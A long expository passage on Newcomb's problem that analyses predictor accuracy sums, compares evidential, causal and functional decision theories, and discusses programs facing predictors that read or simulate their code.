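### Accuracy given the choice and accuracy given the forecast

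We can also read John's table by column. The predictor predicted "work" on 261 days, and John worked on 243 of them (93%). It predicted "home" on 104 days, and he stayed at home on all of them (100%). These are probabilities of the choice given the prediction, whereas conditional accuracies are probabilities of the prediction given the choice. The predictor's conditional accuracy is perfect for work, but only its "home" predictions are always right, because all its errors are predictions of "work" on days when John stays at home.

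Machine learning researchers call these two quantities recall and precision. For "work", John's predictor has a recall of 100% and a precision of 93%.

The two can differ greatly if one choice is rare. In an example from Foulle, a model is right about 999 of every 1,000 cases in each of two classes, and then one class becomes a million times larger. The equivalent in Newcomb's problem is a predictor that is right about 99.9% of one-boxers and 99.9% of two-boxers, in a population with a million two-boxers for every one-boxer. Only about one in a thousand of the players predicted to take one box does so. The predictor's S is still 1.998, because S does not depend on how common each choice is.

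A player in Newcomb's problem needs to know the predictor's accuracy given each choice, because the player doesn't know the forecast and is comparing what to expect after taking one box with what to expect after taking both. "The predictor is right 99% of the time" does not supply this. Levi (1978), in *Newcomb's many problems*, first published in 1975, considered the problem underspecified for a similar reason. According to Neal, Levi took high accuracy to mean that the predictor is right about most players overall, and argued that this leaves the solution indeterminate because EDT needs the accuracy for each option.

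A simple case supports Levi. Suppose 99% of players take both boxes and the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone. It is right 99% of the time, but it never puts a million in anyone's box. One-boxers get nothing and two-boxers get $1,000, so even EDT recommends taking both. Neal replies that requiring high accuracy for each option is natural, because this measures the predictor's skill regardless of how many players take one box. The reply seems right, but it adds a condition that many statements of the problem leave out.

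### What S is worth to a bettor

The accuracy sum also has a value in money. Suppose a bookmaker knows only how often John goes to work and offers bets on what he will do at base-rate odds, meaning odds that are fair given only that knowledge. A winning $1 bet on "work" then returns 365/243 = $1.50, including the stake, and a winning $1 bet on "home" returns 365/122 = $2.99. Someone who bet $1 on "work" every day would win 243 times and get back $365 over the year, the same amount they staked.

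A bettor who follows the predictor does much better. The 243 correct bets on "work" return $365, the 104 correct bets on "home" return $311, and the 18 wrong bets return nothing. The bettor stakes $365 in total and gets back $676, an average of $1.85 per dollar, which is S.

This holds for any predictor and any number of options. At base-rate odds, a winning $1 bet on option i returns 1/P(A = i) dollars. The average return from always betting on the predicted option is therefore

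Σᵢ P(G = i and A = i) × 1/P(A = i) = Σᵢ P(G = i | A = i) = S.

An agent who accepts bets against the predictor at these odds loses S − 1 dollars per dollar staked. The sum also affects when a seller can profit from a buyer by putting money in the boxes she predicts he won't take.

With two options, S − 1 is Youden's index, a standard statistic that W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. The philosopher C. S. Peirce had published the formula in 1884. The index runs from −1 to 1, and it is 0 if the test result is independent of the disease. Powers derived the same quantity from betting and called it bookmaker informedness. It measures where a bettor stands between someone who guesses, who breaks even against a fair bookmaker in the long run, and someone with certain knowledge, who wins every time.

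Powers interprets informedness as the probability that a prediction is informed and not a guess. A predictor that knows the answer with probability B and otherwise guesses, choosing "work" with probability g, has conditional accuracies of B + (1 − B)g for "work" and B + (1 − B)(1 − g) for "home". These add up to 1 + B for any g, so its informedness is B. John's predictor has the same conditional accuracies as one that knows the answer 85% of the time and guesses "work" the rest of the time.

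With more than two options, S − 1 differs from informedness. Powers calculates informedness as a weighted average of two-way scores, one for each option against all the others, so it never exceeds 1. With n options, S − 1 can be as high as n − 1, because a winning bet on one of many options pays more than a winning bet on one of two.

### Whose probabilities these are

A deterministic program with a fixed input does only one thing. If it takes one box, the forecast is either right or wrong, so the conditional accuracy for one-boxing is 1 or 0. The conditional accuracy for two-boxing is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by P(A = 2), which is zero. To give S a value, we need a range of cases in which the agent sometimes takes each option. We can consider a population of programs, some of which take one box and some both, or give one program many different inputs, as with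 John's 365 mornings. The probabilities can also express the uncertainty of someone who hasn't yet worked out what the program will do.

The answer can therefore depend on whose probabilities are used. Neal distinguishes an outside observer's probabilities, which are based on objective information such as past results, from the player's, which take account of everything the player knows. His version of the problem requires the two to match, so nothing the player knows, such as living in Paris, having a headache or having hated a course in decision theory, should change the probability that the forecast is right given either choice. He points out that players find this easier to believe of a predictor that is 99.99% accurate than of one that is 90% accurate, because it is not hard to imagine belonging to an unusual tenth of the population.

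Neal discusses a story by the philosophers Viger, Hefer and Viger that fails this requirement. An oracle called Cassandra is right about 99% of the contestants on a game show. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and Cassandra asked her only about her studies. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and leaves with $1,000.

Neal argues that she could have known the box was empty before she chose, since she knew that philosophy graduate students overwhelmingly take both boxes and that Cassandra had no other information to use. For her, the forecast is wrong if she takes one box and right if she takes both. Her conditional accuracies are therefore 0 and 1, so her S is 1, even if Cassandra's record looks impressive to the audience.

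To repair the story, Neal supposes that the student has just started her course and hasn't heard what her fellow students think. She can then treat her own inclination as evidence of what philosophy students generally do, and so of what Cassandra predicted. But Neal also supposes that she is a former military intelligence officer. If she thinks this makes her unlike other philosophy students, she again has no reason to apply the 99% to herself.

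The gap between public and personal accuracy also appears among Neal's randomisers, who take one box with probability 0.8 or 0.2. The predictor that can tell the two groups apart correctly predicts 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers, so an observer calculates S = 1.6. A player who knows that their own probability is 0.8 can deduce the forecast, so for that player the conditional accuracies are 1 and 0, and S is 1.

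The player and the observer still agree that the forecast has an 80% chance of being right overall, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Neal considers a weaker requirement for players who randomise, that only this overall figure match. But a player can meet this requirement with an S of 1, and then the player's choice is no evidence about the forecast.

A bookmaker's knowledge also affects the return from following the predictor. At base-rate odds for the whole population, each option pays $2 for a winning $1 bet, so following the predictor returns 0.8 × $2 = $1.60 on average. A bookmaker who knew that a particular player takes one box with probability 0.8 would pay only $1.25 on one-boxing, and following the predictor would return 0.8 × $1.25 = $1 on average.

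John's predictor also loses its advantage against anyone who knows what day it is, because its conditional accuracies sum to 1.85 only through the difference between weekdays and weekends. On weekdays it always predicts "work", so its conditional accuracies are 1 and 0, which sum to 1. On weekends John never works, so there is nothing left to predict.

The value of S therefore depends on what someone already knows as well as on the predictor. EDT weights outcomes by the agent's own credences, so the agent has to use its own S. With Newcomb's payoffs, EDT favours one-boxing once that S exceeds 1.001. A published record of the predictor's results gives the agent the right S only if the agent has no further information about the forecast.

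### Estimating S from a limited number of games

An observer who doesn't know the conditional accuracies has to estimate them from results. If nᵢ agents took option i, and each game is independent of the others, the standard error of S is

√(Σᵢ rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)/nᵢ).

In a reasonably large sample, the true value lies within about two standard errors of the estimate 95% of the time.

Suppose a predictor forecasts 20 programs. It is right about 7 of the 10 that take one box and 6 of the 10 that take both, so the estimate of S is 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. The standard error is √(0.21/10 + 0.24/10) = 0.21, which gives a 95% range of about 0.88 to 1.72. This range includes 1, so the predictor may have no skill. With the same success rates and twice as many programs, the range would be about 1.01 to 1.59, which just excludes 1.

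Powers's example with 100 cases and S = 1.20 is also borderline. The standard error of S is 0.097, so the estimate is about two standard errors above 1. He reports that the departure from chance is significant at the 5% level under Fisher's exact test but not under chi-squared tests.

The rarer option usually limits how precise the estimate can be. If only 10 of 1,000 programs take one box and the predictor is right about 7 of them, the standard error is at least √(0.21/10) = 0.14, however well we know the accuracy for the other 990.

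The formula fails if the predictor has been right every time about some option, because rᵢ(1 − rᵢ) is then zero. If the predictor is right about three one-boxers out of three, for example, the formula gives no uncertainty in its accuracy for that option. But a predictor with a true conditional accuracy of only 37% would also get all three right about 5% of the time, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05.

It is also easy to overcount observations when the agents are programs. If a deterministic program plays against a deterministic predictor 1,000 times with the same input, the result is the same every time, so the 1,000 plays count as one observation. Plays by different programs that share most of their code are nearly as redundant, because a predictor that misreads the shared code will probably be wrong about all of them.

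## Evidential and causal answers to an imperfect predictor

Write K for the visible sum and M for the hidden prize, so that K = $1,000 and M = $1,000,000 in the standard problem. A one-boxer gets M if the predictor is right, which has probability r₁. A two-boxer always gets K, and gets M as well if the predictor is wrong, which has probability 1 − r₂. The values under EDT are therefore

one-boxing: r₁M

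two-boxing: K + (1 − r₂)M

EDT recommends one-boxing if the first value is larger. Dividing both by M and rearranging gives the condition

r₁ + r₂ > 1 + K/M.

The left side is the accuracy sum S, calculated from the agent's own credences. With the standard payoffs, S must exceed 1.001, so a predictor that is equally accurate about both options must be right more than 50.05% of the time.

The mathematician Norman Wildberger put the condition in this form in a video. Briggs explains it in *A Twist In A Solution To Newcomb's Paradox*, using K for the ratio of the hidden prize to the visible sum, which makes the right side 1 + 1/K. At one point Briggs gives the accuracy sum of an infallible oracle as 1 instead of 2, an error two readers corrected in the comments. Briggs concludes that a player facing an oracle should take one box if the hidden prize is at least as large as the visible sum, which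 depends on the accuracy sum being 2.

The threshold rises as the hidden prize shrinks:

| Hidden prize ÷ visible sum | S must exceed | Accuracy needed if equal for both options |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.001 | above 50.05% |
| 100 | 1.01 | above 50.5% |
| 10 | 1.1 | above 55% |
| 2 | 1.5 | above 75% |
| 1 | 2 | impossible |

Neal notes that some authors use a ratio of 100 or 10, perhaps because that makes it more plausible that each extra dollar is worth the same to the player.

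EDT's recommendation depends only on the sum of the two accuracies, S. Suppose a predictor correctly predicts 10% of one-boxers and 95% of two-boxers, so S is 1.05. Under EDT, one-boxing is then worth $100,000 and two-boxing is worth $51,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box, although nine out of ten people who do so get nothing.

Under EDT, one-boxing is worth M(S − 1) − K more than two-boxing. With the standard payoffs, each 0.01 by which S exceeds 1 adds $10,000 to this difference, so a small chance of facing a good predictor is enough to favour one-boxing. Suppose a program assigns 99% probability to facing a predictor that guesses blindly and 1% to facing one that has run a copy of its code, and its choice is no evidence about which it faces. Then S = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01, and EDT favours one-boxing by $9,000.

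Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. At that accuracy, EDT values one-boxing at $600,000 and two-boxing at $401,000, and Neal thinks that many people would take one box. Shafir and Tversky tested how people respond to much higher stated accuracies. They offered 20 points in the visible box and told participants that 92% of one-boxers had found 250 points in the other box, compared with 17% of two-boxers. This gives an S of 0.92 + 0.83 = 1.75, well above the threshold of 1.08, and 65% of the participants took one box. But Neal puts the stakes at around a dollar, so we can't infer much about what people would do for a million.

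### Why the threshold doesn't move a CDT agent

In the 2013 exchange that incogn started, another participant objected that a causal decision theorist would not put r₁ and r₂ into Wildberger's formula. CDT instead uses the probability of each forecast under an outside intervention that sets the act. The act has no effect on an earlier forecast, so these are the unconditional probabilities P(G = 1) and P(G = 2), where G is the forecast. They add up to 1 whatever the predictor's record, so the condition becomes 1 > 1 + K/M, which is false for any positive K.

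Sjölander defines setting an act from outside using models in which an equation determines each variable from its causes. To find what would happen if an agent took some act, we replace the equation for the act with the act itself and leave the other equations unchanged. If the agent is a program, an operator could do this physically by overwriting its output after the predictor has filled the box.

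Suppose half of a large group of programs take one box and half take both, and the predictor is correct for 90% of each half. The two accuracies then add up to S = 1.8, and half of the opaque boxes are full. Now suppose the operator ignores the programs' outputs and tosses a coin to decide what each one takes. The opaque box will be full for half of the programs made to take one box and half of those made to take both, so the predictor is correct for 50% of each group and the accuracies add up to 1. EDT uses the accuracies from the first case, and CDT uses those from the second.

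Incogn replied that a CDT agent who uses the unconditional probabilities has discarded the correlation stated in the problem. Causalists again answer that correlation is not influence. A CDT agent about to take both boxes can be 90% sure that the opaque one is empty, and can bet accordingly. The operator example supports this answer, because its predictor is highly accurate even though changing the act would not change the forecast.

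A participant in the same exchange suggested a weaker defence, that the predictor earned its record on other agents and may be wrong about a causal decision theorist. This amounts to denying that r₁ and r₂ apply to this agent. If they don't, EDT may also recommend two boxes, in which case the two theories no longer disagree. The defence is also implausible when the predictor reads code, because its forecast is then based on this agent's own code.

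### Is the predictor's accuracy irrelevant?

Wolpert and Benford attribute the two incompatible probability models described earlier to a one-boxer called Fearful and a two-boxer called Realist. Their proof of the incompatibility covers any accuracy above 50%, so they call the assumption of perfect prediction a "red herring" and conclude that accuracy is irrelevant. In another version of the paper, they say the payoffs are irrelevant too.

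The predictor's accuracy affects what Fearful should do, even if it is irrelevant to whether the models clash. By Wolpert and Benford's own simplified argument, Fearful should take one box only if the predictor is accurate enough. If the predictor is right 50.02% of the time about each option, one-boxing is worth $500,200 in Fearful's model and two-boxing is worth $500,800. Fearful and Realist then both take two boxes, although their models are still incompatible. They also agree, at any accuracy, if the hidden prize is smaller than the visible sum.

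Neal objects that Realist's model leaves the predictor with no skill. In support, he cites the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote in 1981 that CDT must use unconditional credences about how outcomes depend on acts, not credences conditional on the act. If the choice and the forecast had to be independent, as they are in Realist's model, the two kinds of credence would be equal and Lewis would have had no reason to insist on one.

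Wolpert and Benford deliberately avoid the concept of causality, which they regard as controversial. They also claim that nothing would change if the algorithm made its "prediction" after the choice. Whether that is true depends on what the algorithm can see. If it fills the box after the program has run but reads only the code, the output still does not affect the box, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. If it reads the output, the output determines what goes into the box, and CDT recommends taking only one. Both algorithms could be right every time, so the joint probabilities of choice and prediction could be the same in the two cases. Those probabilities alone therefore do not determine what CDT recommends.

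### Neal's case for two boxes

Neal argues for two-boxing when the predictor relies on statistics about similar people, but for one-boxing when it simulates the player's thoughts. He begins with the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion tends to cause both smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Susan would enjoy smoking but cares much more about avoiding cancer. Nearly everyone agrees that she should smoke, since abstaining would not remove the lesion.

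Under EDT, it seems Susan should abstain, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. EDT's defenders reply that the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke. Susan can notice this desire before she decides, and once she has, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion. Philosophers call this reply the tickle defence.

Neal changes the story to rule out this reply. Everyone now wants to smoke and knows all the facts, including the result of a randomised trial that found no difference in cancer rates between people assigned to smoke and people assigned to abstain. The lesion works by inclining people towards a decision rule, such as CDT, that tells them to smoke. Since everyone has the desire to smoke, it is not evidence of the lesion, but deciding to smoke is. Neal would still smoke. He admits that this is an intuitive judgement, but asks how anyone who would smoke in the original story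 could justify abstaining in this one.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, thinks it absurd that a lesion could work this way. A lesion that makes people smoke would also do so in people who have never heard of the correlation, and for them CDT and EDT agree. Neal replies that we can imagine a population in which everyone has heard of it. The idea is also less strange for programs, since a shared library could easily determine which decision rule many of them use.

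Neal's next case is an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for a whole population. It estimates what share of people take one box, then fills everyone's opaque box if the share is above half and leaves everyone's empty if it is below. Suppose the players know that the share is either 80% or 20%, and a player considers these equally likely. If players regard themselves as typical, their own choice is evidence about the majority. After taking one box, a player's credence that the share is 80%, and so that the box is full, should be

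(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

By the same reasoning, a player who takes both boxes should be 80% sure that the opaque box is empty. S is 1.6, and EDT recommends taking one box.

To see who ends up richer, imagine two towns of 1,000 people each, one for each possible share:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Town where 80% take one box | 800 people, $1,000,000 each | 200 people, $1,001,000 each |
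| Town where 20% take one box | 200 people, $0 each | 800 people, $1,000 each |
| Average over both towns | $800,000 | $201,000 |

In both towns, two-boxers are $1,000 richer than their one-boxing neighbours. Neal concludes that one-boxers cannot ask the two-boxers around them "Why ain'cha rich?", the usual name for the argument from winnings. He is right about comparisons within a town, but an evidentialist can compare averages over both towns, which favour one-boxing and are the values that EDT assigns. One-boxers have the higher average because most of them live in the town with full boxes, though taking one box cannot move anyone there.

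Neal then returns to the standard problem, with separate forecasts for different people. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and ancestry. A predictor is right 80% of the time, but the players don't know how. It may use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. A player who takes both boxes expects the opaque one to be empty, but has only a vague idea of the common causes behind the correlation.

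Neal argues that if you knew exactly how your upbringing and other influences connected your choice to the forecast, you would take both boxes, whatever the connection was. By the sure-thing principle, if you prefer one act to another in every possible state of the world, you should also prefer it when you don't know the state. You should therefore take both boxes even if you don't know how your choice and the forecast are connected.

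Shafir and Tversky found that people sometimes violate this principle. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, some participants defected when they knew the other player's move, whichever move it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. Shafir and Tversky call this quasi-magical thinking and suggest that it may also explain some one-boxing, though this explanation would not prove one-boxers wrong.

The philosopher John Pollock gives a simpler version of Neal's argument. Suppose the predictor relies on a gene with two variants, and you can take a genetic test before choosing. Once you know your variant, you know what is in the opaque box, and Pollock says everyone agrees that you should then take both boxes. If you would take both after either result, you may as well do so without the test.

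Ahmed rejects the last step. The choice is a symptom of what is in the box only until the test reveals the contents, so an evidentialist can consistently favour one box before the test and both boxes after it. Ahmed says that assuming only causal knowledge could make such a difference would beg the question against EDT.

This reply exposes a premise in the sure-thing argument about when the principle applies. Everyone has to restrict the principle. A student might reason, "I will either pass or fail, and in both cases I would rather not have studied," which is a bad argument because studying affects whether the student passes. Causalists therefore apply the principle only to states that the act doesn't influence, while evidentialists apply it only to states about which the act gives no evidence. Newcomb's problem meets the causalists' restriction but not the evidentialists', so Neal's argument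 is valid for anyone who already accepts the causalists' restriction. The smoking cases give some support for accepting it, since nearly everyone's judgement about the original story fits it without a tickle defence.

### The argument from average winnings

Evidentialists have an argument that doesn't need this principle. Neal quotes Ahmed and Huw Price, who wrote in 2012 that one-boxing "has a better average return" than two-boxing. They assumed a predictor that is right 95% of the time, but Neal notes that the argument seems to apply equally at 51%, where one-boxers average $510,000 and two-boxers $491,000. A player with no reason to think they are exceptional should expect the average for whichever option they take.

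The causalist replies as in the case of the two towns, but sorts players by what their opaque box held. Suppose there are 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers, and the predictor is correct for 90% of each group. The one-boxers average $900,000 and the two-boxers $101,000. But 900 of the one-boxers had a full opaque box, and only 100 of the two-boxers did. Two-boxers left with $1,000 more than one-boxers whose opaque box held the same amount. If asked why they aren't rich, most two-boxers can answer that their opaque box was empty and that they would have left with nothing if they had taken it alone.

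This reply is strong because the argument from averages would also apply to the smoking lesion. People who abstain get less cancer on average than smokers, but almost nobody thinks this gives Susan a reason to abstain. An evidentialist can answer that we should compare people with the same desire to smoke, among whom the difference disappears. But evidentialists can't give this answer in Neal's version, where the lesion affects only the decision rule. Those who rely on average winnings must either tell people in that story to abstain or explain why the average matters only in Newcomb's problem.

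Pollock's reply is less successful. He says that if the two gene variants are equally common, a rational, informed player who takes both boxes will receive $501,000 on average. This would be true if the player's reasoning had no connection with the gene. But Neal points out that a two-boxer in a Newcomb problem must expect an empty box. A player who expects a full box half the time, whatever they choose, has an S of 1 and isn't in a Newcomb problem.

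Causalists, for their part, argue that one-boxers could have done better. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a discussion of Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, states the principle behind this argument, which is that you should not choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would make you better off. Ahmed answers that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for sequences of choices, and he presents cases in which CDT appears to violate the sequential version. If he is right, causalists who rely on the principle for single choices must explain why it fails for sequences.

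### Which average should count

Sjölander complains that authors often claim one decision theory outperforms another without defining what it means to perform well. Newcomb's problem shows why this matters. With the 2,000 players above, there are two ways to compare the options:

| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Average among players who chose the option | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Average if an operator imposed it on everyone after the boxes were filled | $500,000 | $501,000 |

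Ahmed and Price's argument uses the top row, and the argument that one-boxers could have done better uses the bottom row. Pollock's $501,000 also belongs in the bottom row, so it isn't what actual two-boxers earn.

Evidentialists and causalists agree on all four figures. Anyone could check them by recording what the players win, then overwriting their choices and recording the results again. More data about the predictor would change the figures but would not settle which row should guide a choice. That depends on whether an agent has a reason to take an act that is evidence of a good outcome but does not cause it, which evidentialists accept and causalists deny.

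The smoking cases favour the causalists' answer, at least when the predictor works from statistics. If the player is a program and the predictor has run its code, the same computation produces both the forecast and the choice, so the correlation no longer comes from membership in a category. The operator in the bottom row changes what the program outputs in the game but does not change the predictor's copy. This leaves open whether a program should evaluate its options that way. *Decision theory and "winning"* suggests that anyone unconvinced by the causal reply to the argument from winnings should look for a theory that recommends taking one box.

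## Theories that treat the choice as the output of a program

When a predictor runs a program's code, the same reasoning takes place twice, once in the predictor's computer and once in the game. Under CDT, an agent evaluates each choice by supposing that only the output in the game changes. Under timeless decision theory (TDT) and its successor, functional decision theory (FDT), the agent supposes that the reasoning itself comes out differently, which changes both outputs. According to TDT and FDT, a program should therefore choose the output that would be best if the predictor's copy produced it too.

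### One calculation in two places

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) begins with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected them transistor by transistor and know that they work, but you haven't done the multiplication. Someone you trust tells you the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. You might pay $1 for a bet that returns $10 if the Mongolian calculator shows 669,186, or $1 for a similar bet that the Neptunian one shows 669,168. But you wouldn't pay even ten cents for a bet that returns $100 if both happen, because two working calculators can't show different answers to the same problem.

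An ordinary causal diagram would explain the match by a common cause, such as the factory that made both calculators. But you already know the full state of both machines, so knowing about the factory adds nothing, and the diagram implies that the two displays are independent. You would have to assign 25% to each of the four combinations, including the two that can't happen.

Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to the diagram for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. The node represents your uncertainty about arithmetic. He warns against reading it as a claim that an abstract number acts on the machines.

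### Where each theory makes the change

The same diagram describes Newcomb's problem with a copied player. In Yudkowsky's example, a player called Andy runs on a computer. The experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings at 7 am, run the copy, and fill the box according to its choice. The original Andy chooses at 8 am. The added node is now the result of Andy's reasoning, with one arrow to the copy's choice and another to the original's. TDT compares the options as follows:

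1. Set the result of the reasoning to "one box".
2. Follow the arrows. The copy takes one box, so the experimenters put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. The original also takes one box and receives $1,000,000.
3. Set the result to "both boxes" instead. The copy takes both, so the opaque box stays empty, and the original takes both and receives $1,000.
4. Choose the result with the higher payoff, which is "one box".

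CDT makes its change further down the diagram. It sets the original's choice at 8 am directly and cuts the arrow from the reasoning to that choice, so the copy's choice and the contents of the box stay the same. EDT adds the choice to what the agent knows without cutting any arrows, which changes the probability of everything that correlates with the choice.

| Theory | What it varies | What varies along with it |
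|---|---|---|
| CDT | The output in the game | The payout |
| EDT | What the agent knows about its act | Everything correlated with the act |
| TDT and FDT | The result of the reasoning, wherever it takes place | The copy's choice, the contents of the box and the payout |

Yudkowsky illustrates two complaints about CDT with a causal decision theorist called Bob. Bob has watched a thousand games, and when he sees another player take one box, he correctly infers that the box holds a million. For his own turn, he switches to a diagram in which his choice is no evidence of what the box holds. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should be a special case. A causalist can answer that Bob uses the full diagram to predict himself and cuts it only to compare his options.

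The other complaint is that Bob considers a situation in which he takes one box while his copy takes both, even though they carry out the same computation. This is like imagining that 678 × 987 has a different answer on Neptune. A causalist can avoid the contradiction by imagining that an operator overwrites Bob's output, or that a cosmic ray flips a bit in his computer. Either is possible, but Bob's reasoning would then no longer determine what he does. It isn't obvious why a program should base its conclusion on a case in which that conclusion has no effect.

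### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, replace the calculation node with a more general relation. They say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function. If a scribe writes down what a calculator in Paris shows, the scribe's notes also depend on the function, because a different result would have led to different notes. But if the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, because buying a green one in Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink.

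FDT uses this relation in the way that CDT uses causation. In the notation used earlier for CDT and EDT, where s is a possible prediction,

FDT value of a = Σₛ Cr(s, supposing that the agent's procedure outputs a) × payoff(a, s).

The condition for one-boxing is again S > 1 + K/M, but FDT calculates the accuracy sum S from the probability each forecast would have if the procedure had a given output. If a predictor models the program's reasoning and is right 99% of the time whichever option the program chooses, EDT and FDT both value one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000.

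EDT and FDT disagree when the correlation between choice and outcome comes from something other than a model of the agent's reasoning. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking lesion problem, 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it get cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000, and avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. A lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so FDT assigns the same probability of cancer to smoking and to abstaining, which makes smoking better by $1,000. Without relying on the tickle defence, FDT recommends smoking, which nearly everyone accepts as the right answer, and still takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

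FDT also disagrees with both CDT and EDT when the opaque box is replaced with a transparent one. In this variant, the predictor puts in the million if it expects the player to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing that both boxes are full. A CDT or EDT program that sees the million takes both boxes. FDT still recommends taking only the million, because if the program's procedure were to take both boxes at this point, the predictor would probably have left that box empty. If the predictor is 99% accurate, programs that take only the million when they see it average about $990,000, while programs that take both boxes average $11,000.

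Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver offers a lift to a traveller dying in the desert in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the payment, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the traveller is lying about intending to pay. A traveller who would refuse to pay once in the city probably never gets there. Many people think the traveller should pay but would take both boxes when they can see the million. The two problems have the same structure, so Yudkowsky and Soares distrust intuitions that treat them differently.

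### Rewriting the code before it is read

FDT doesn't require a program to change its code. A CDT agent would overwrite its own code to prepare for the game, but would take both boxes if it still used CDT when the game began, as Casper notes in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020).

A CDT program that can rewrite itself and an FDT program act differently when a predictor read their code before the rewrite. For example, suppose a CDT program can rewrite itself at noon and will face two predictors that evening. One read its code at 11 am, including the instructions for rewriting itself, and the other will read it at 1 pm. The rewrite can influence only the 1 pm forecast, so the best new code by CDT's standards takes one box against the 1 pm predictor and both boxes against the 11 am predictor. If both forecasts are right, this program earns $1,001,000 over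 the two games. An FDT program takes one box each time and earns $2,000,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT, because they think a correct theory should endorse its own continued use. They also point out that committing in advance takes foresight and sometimes money, whereas an FDT agent, without any prior commitment, acts the way it would have committed to act. Some causal decision theorists, including the philosopher James Joyce, regard the inconsistency over time as rational.

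Early commitment also helps to answer Nozick's challenge to one-boxers, which was to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like the smoking lesion, where they too would take the dominant option. Yudkowsky replies that a CDT agent would bind itself to one-boxing before the prediction, but would have no reason to bind itself to abstaining from smoking. Causalists can recognise this difference, but it doesn't refute two-boxing, because they can say that it disappears once the predictor has filled the box.

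### If the program may be the predictor's copy

Neal uses only causal decision theory to argue for one-boxing against a predictor that simulates the player. If the player is the simulation, its choice comes first and causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

Let s be a program's credence that it is the simulation. If it is, taking one box instead of two adds M to the original's winnings, whatever the original does. If it is the original, taking one box loses K. Under CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is therefore

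sM − (1 − s)K.

This is positive if s is greater than K/(M + K), which is 1,000/1,001,000 with the standard payoffs, or just under 0.1%. Neal sets s at one half because there is one original and one simulation. The formula, which doesn't include the predictor's accuracy, then gives $500,000 − $500 = $499,500, the same figure he reaches by averaging over the four possible situations.

In the same situation, EDT values one-boxing more than two-boxing by $999,000 × R, where R is the predictor's accuracy. With a nearly perfect predictor, this is about twice CDT's figure, because CDT counts only what one run of the program causes, while EDT also counts what the choice indicates about the other run. Neal notes that if both runs take one box, their combined gain is 2 × $499,500 = $999,000.

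The argument assumes that the simulation cares about the original's money. A simulation that cares only about its own fate has nothing at stake, so it should choose as if it were the original, and CDT then recommends both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in a person who can't tell which of the two they are. Whether a program is indifferent depends on how its programmer wrote the goal. A program that maximises the balance of a particular bank account has the same goal in both runs. If its goal is money paid to whichever computer it is running on, the copy has no reason to help the original.

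Neal also assumes that a detailed enough simulation of a person is conscious. Otherwise, players who know they are conscious would know they are not simulations. A program without consciousness has no such evidence, so it can't tell which run it is if both runs receive the same input and reason alike. Neal doesn't claim that his answer for people carries over to AIs. He says this may depend on whether two identical runs make two conscious beings or one. Someone who says they make one may deny that the program can sensibly ask which run it is. If the question does make sense, the program can be quite unsure of the answer and still meet the 0.1% threshold.

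The original and a simulation can act differently if the player chooses at random. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority, and a player whose random choice is independent in each run. If the player takes one box with probability p in every run, the expected payoff is highest when p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, or p ≈ 0.99983. A single simulation that takes both boxes doesn't change the majority, and the original sometimes takes both boxes and gets the extra $1,000. The player gains only eight cents on average compared with always taking one box, but CDT and EDT both recommend randomizing this way.

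This argument for one-boxing works only if the predictor runs something that the program could mistake for itself. A predictor may instead prove what the code outputs. Yudkowsky compares this with the story of the young Gauss, who summed the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. A program that knows its predictor works this way has s = 0. CDT then recommends taking both boxes, while FDT still recommends taking one, because the proof depends on what the program's procedure outputs. Neal's argument therefore covers fewer of the cases here, since a predictor can be nearly perfect without simulating the program.

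### Proving one's own output

FDT tells a program to suppose that its procedure had a different output, but it isn't easy to write code that does this. One natural method is to search for proofs of statements such as "if this program takes one box, it receives $1,000,000". This method can fail, as in Demski and Garrabrant's example of a program that takes $5 instead of $10.

The program knows its own code and the payoffs. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. No such proof should exist, but consider the statement "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing":

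1. Suppose this statement has a proof. The program finds it and takes the $5.
2. The program then gets $5, so the first half of the statement is true.
3. The program doesn't take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement whose condition is false counts as true, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if the statement has a proof, it is true. The program's proof system can establish this from the code, and by Löb's theorem, which also made two FairBots cooperate, it can then prove the statement itself.

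If the program searches for long enough, it finds this proof and takes the $5. The proof is valid, but the statement it proves is true only because the program never takes the $10, so the statement doesn't show what would have happened if the program had taken the $10.

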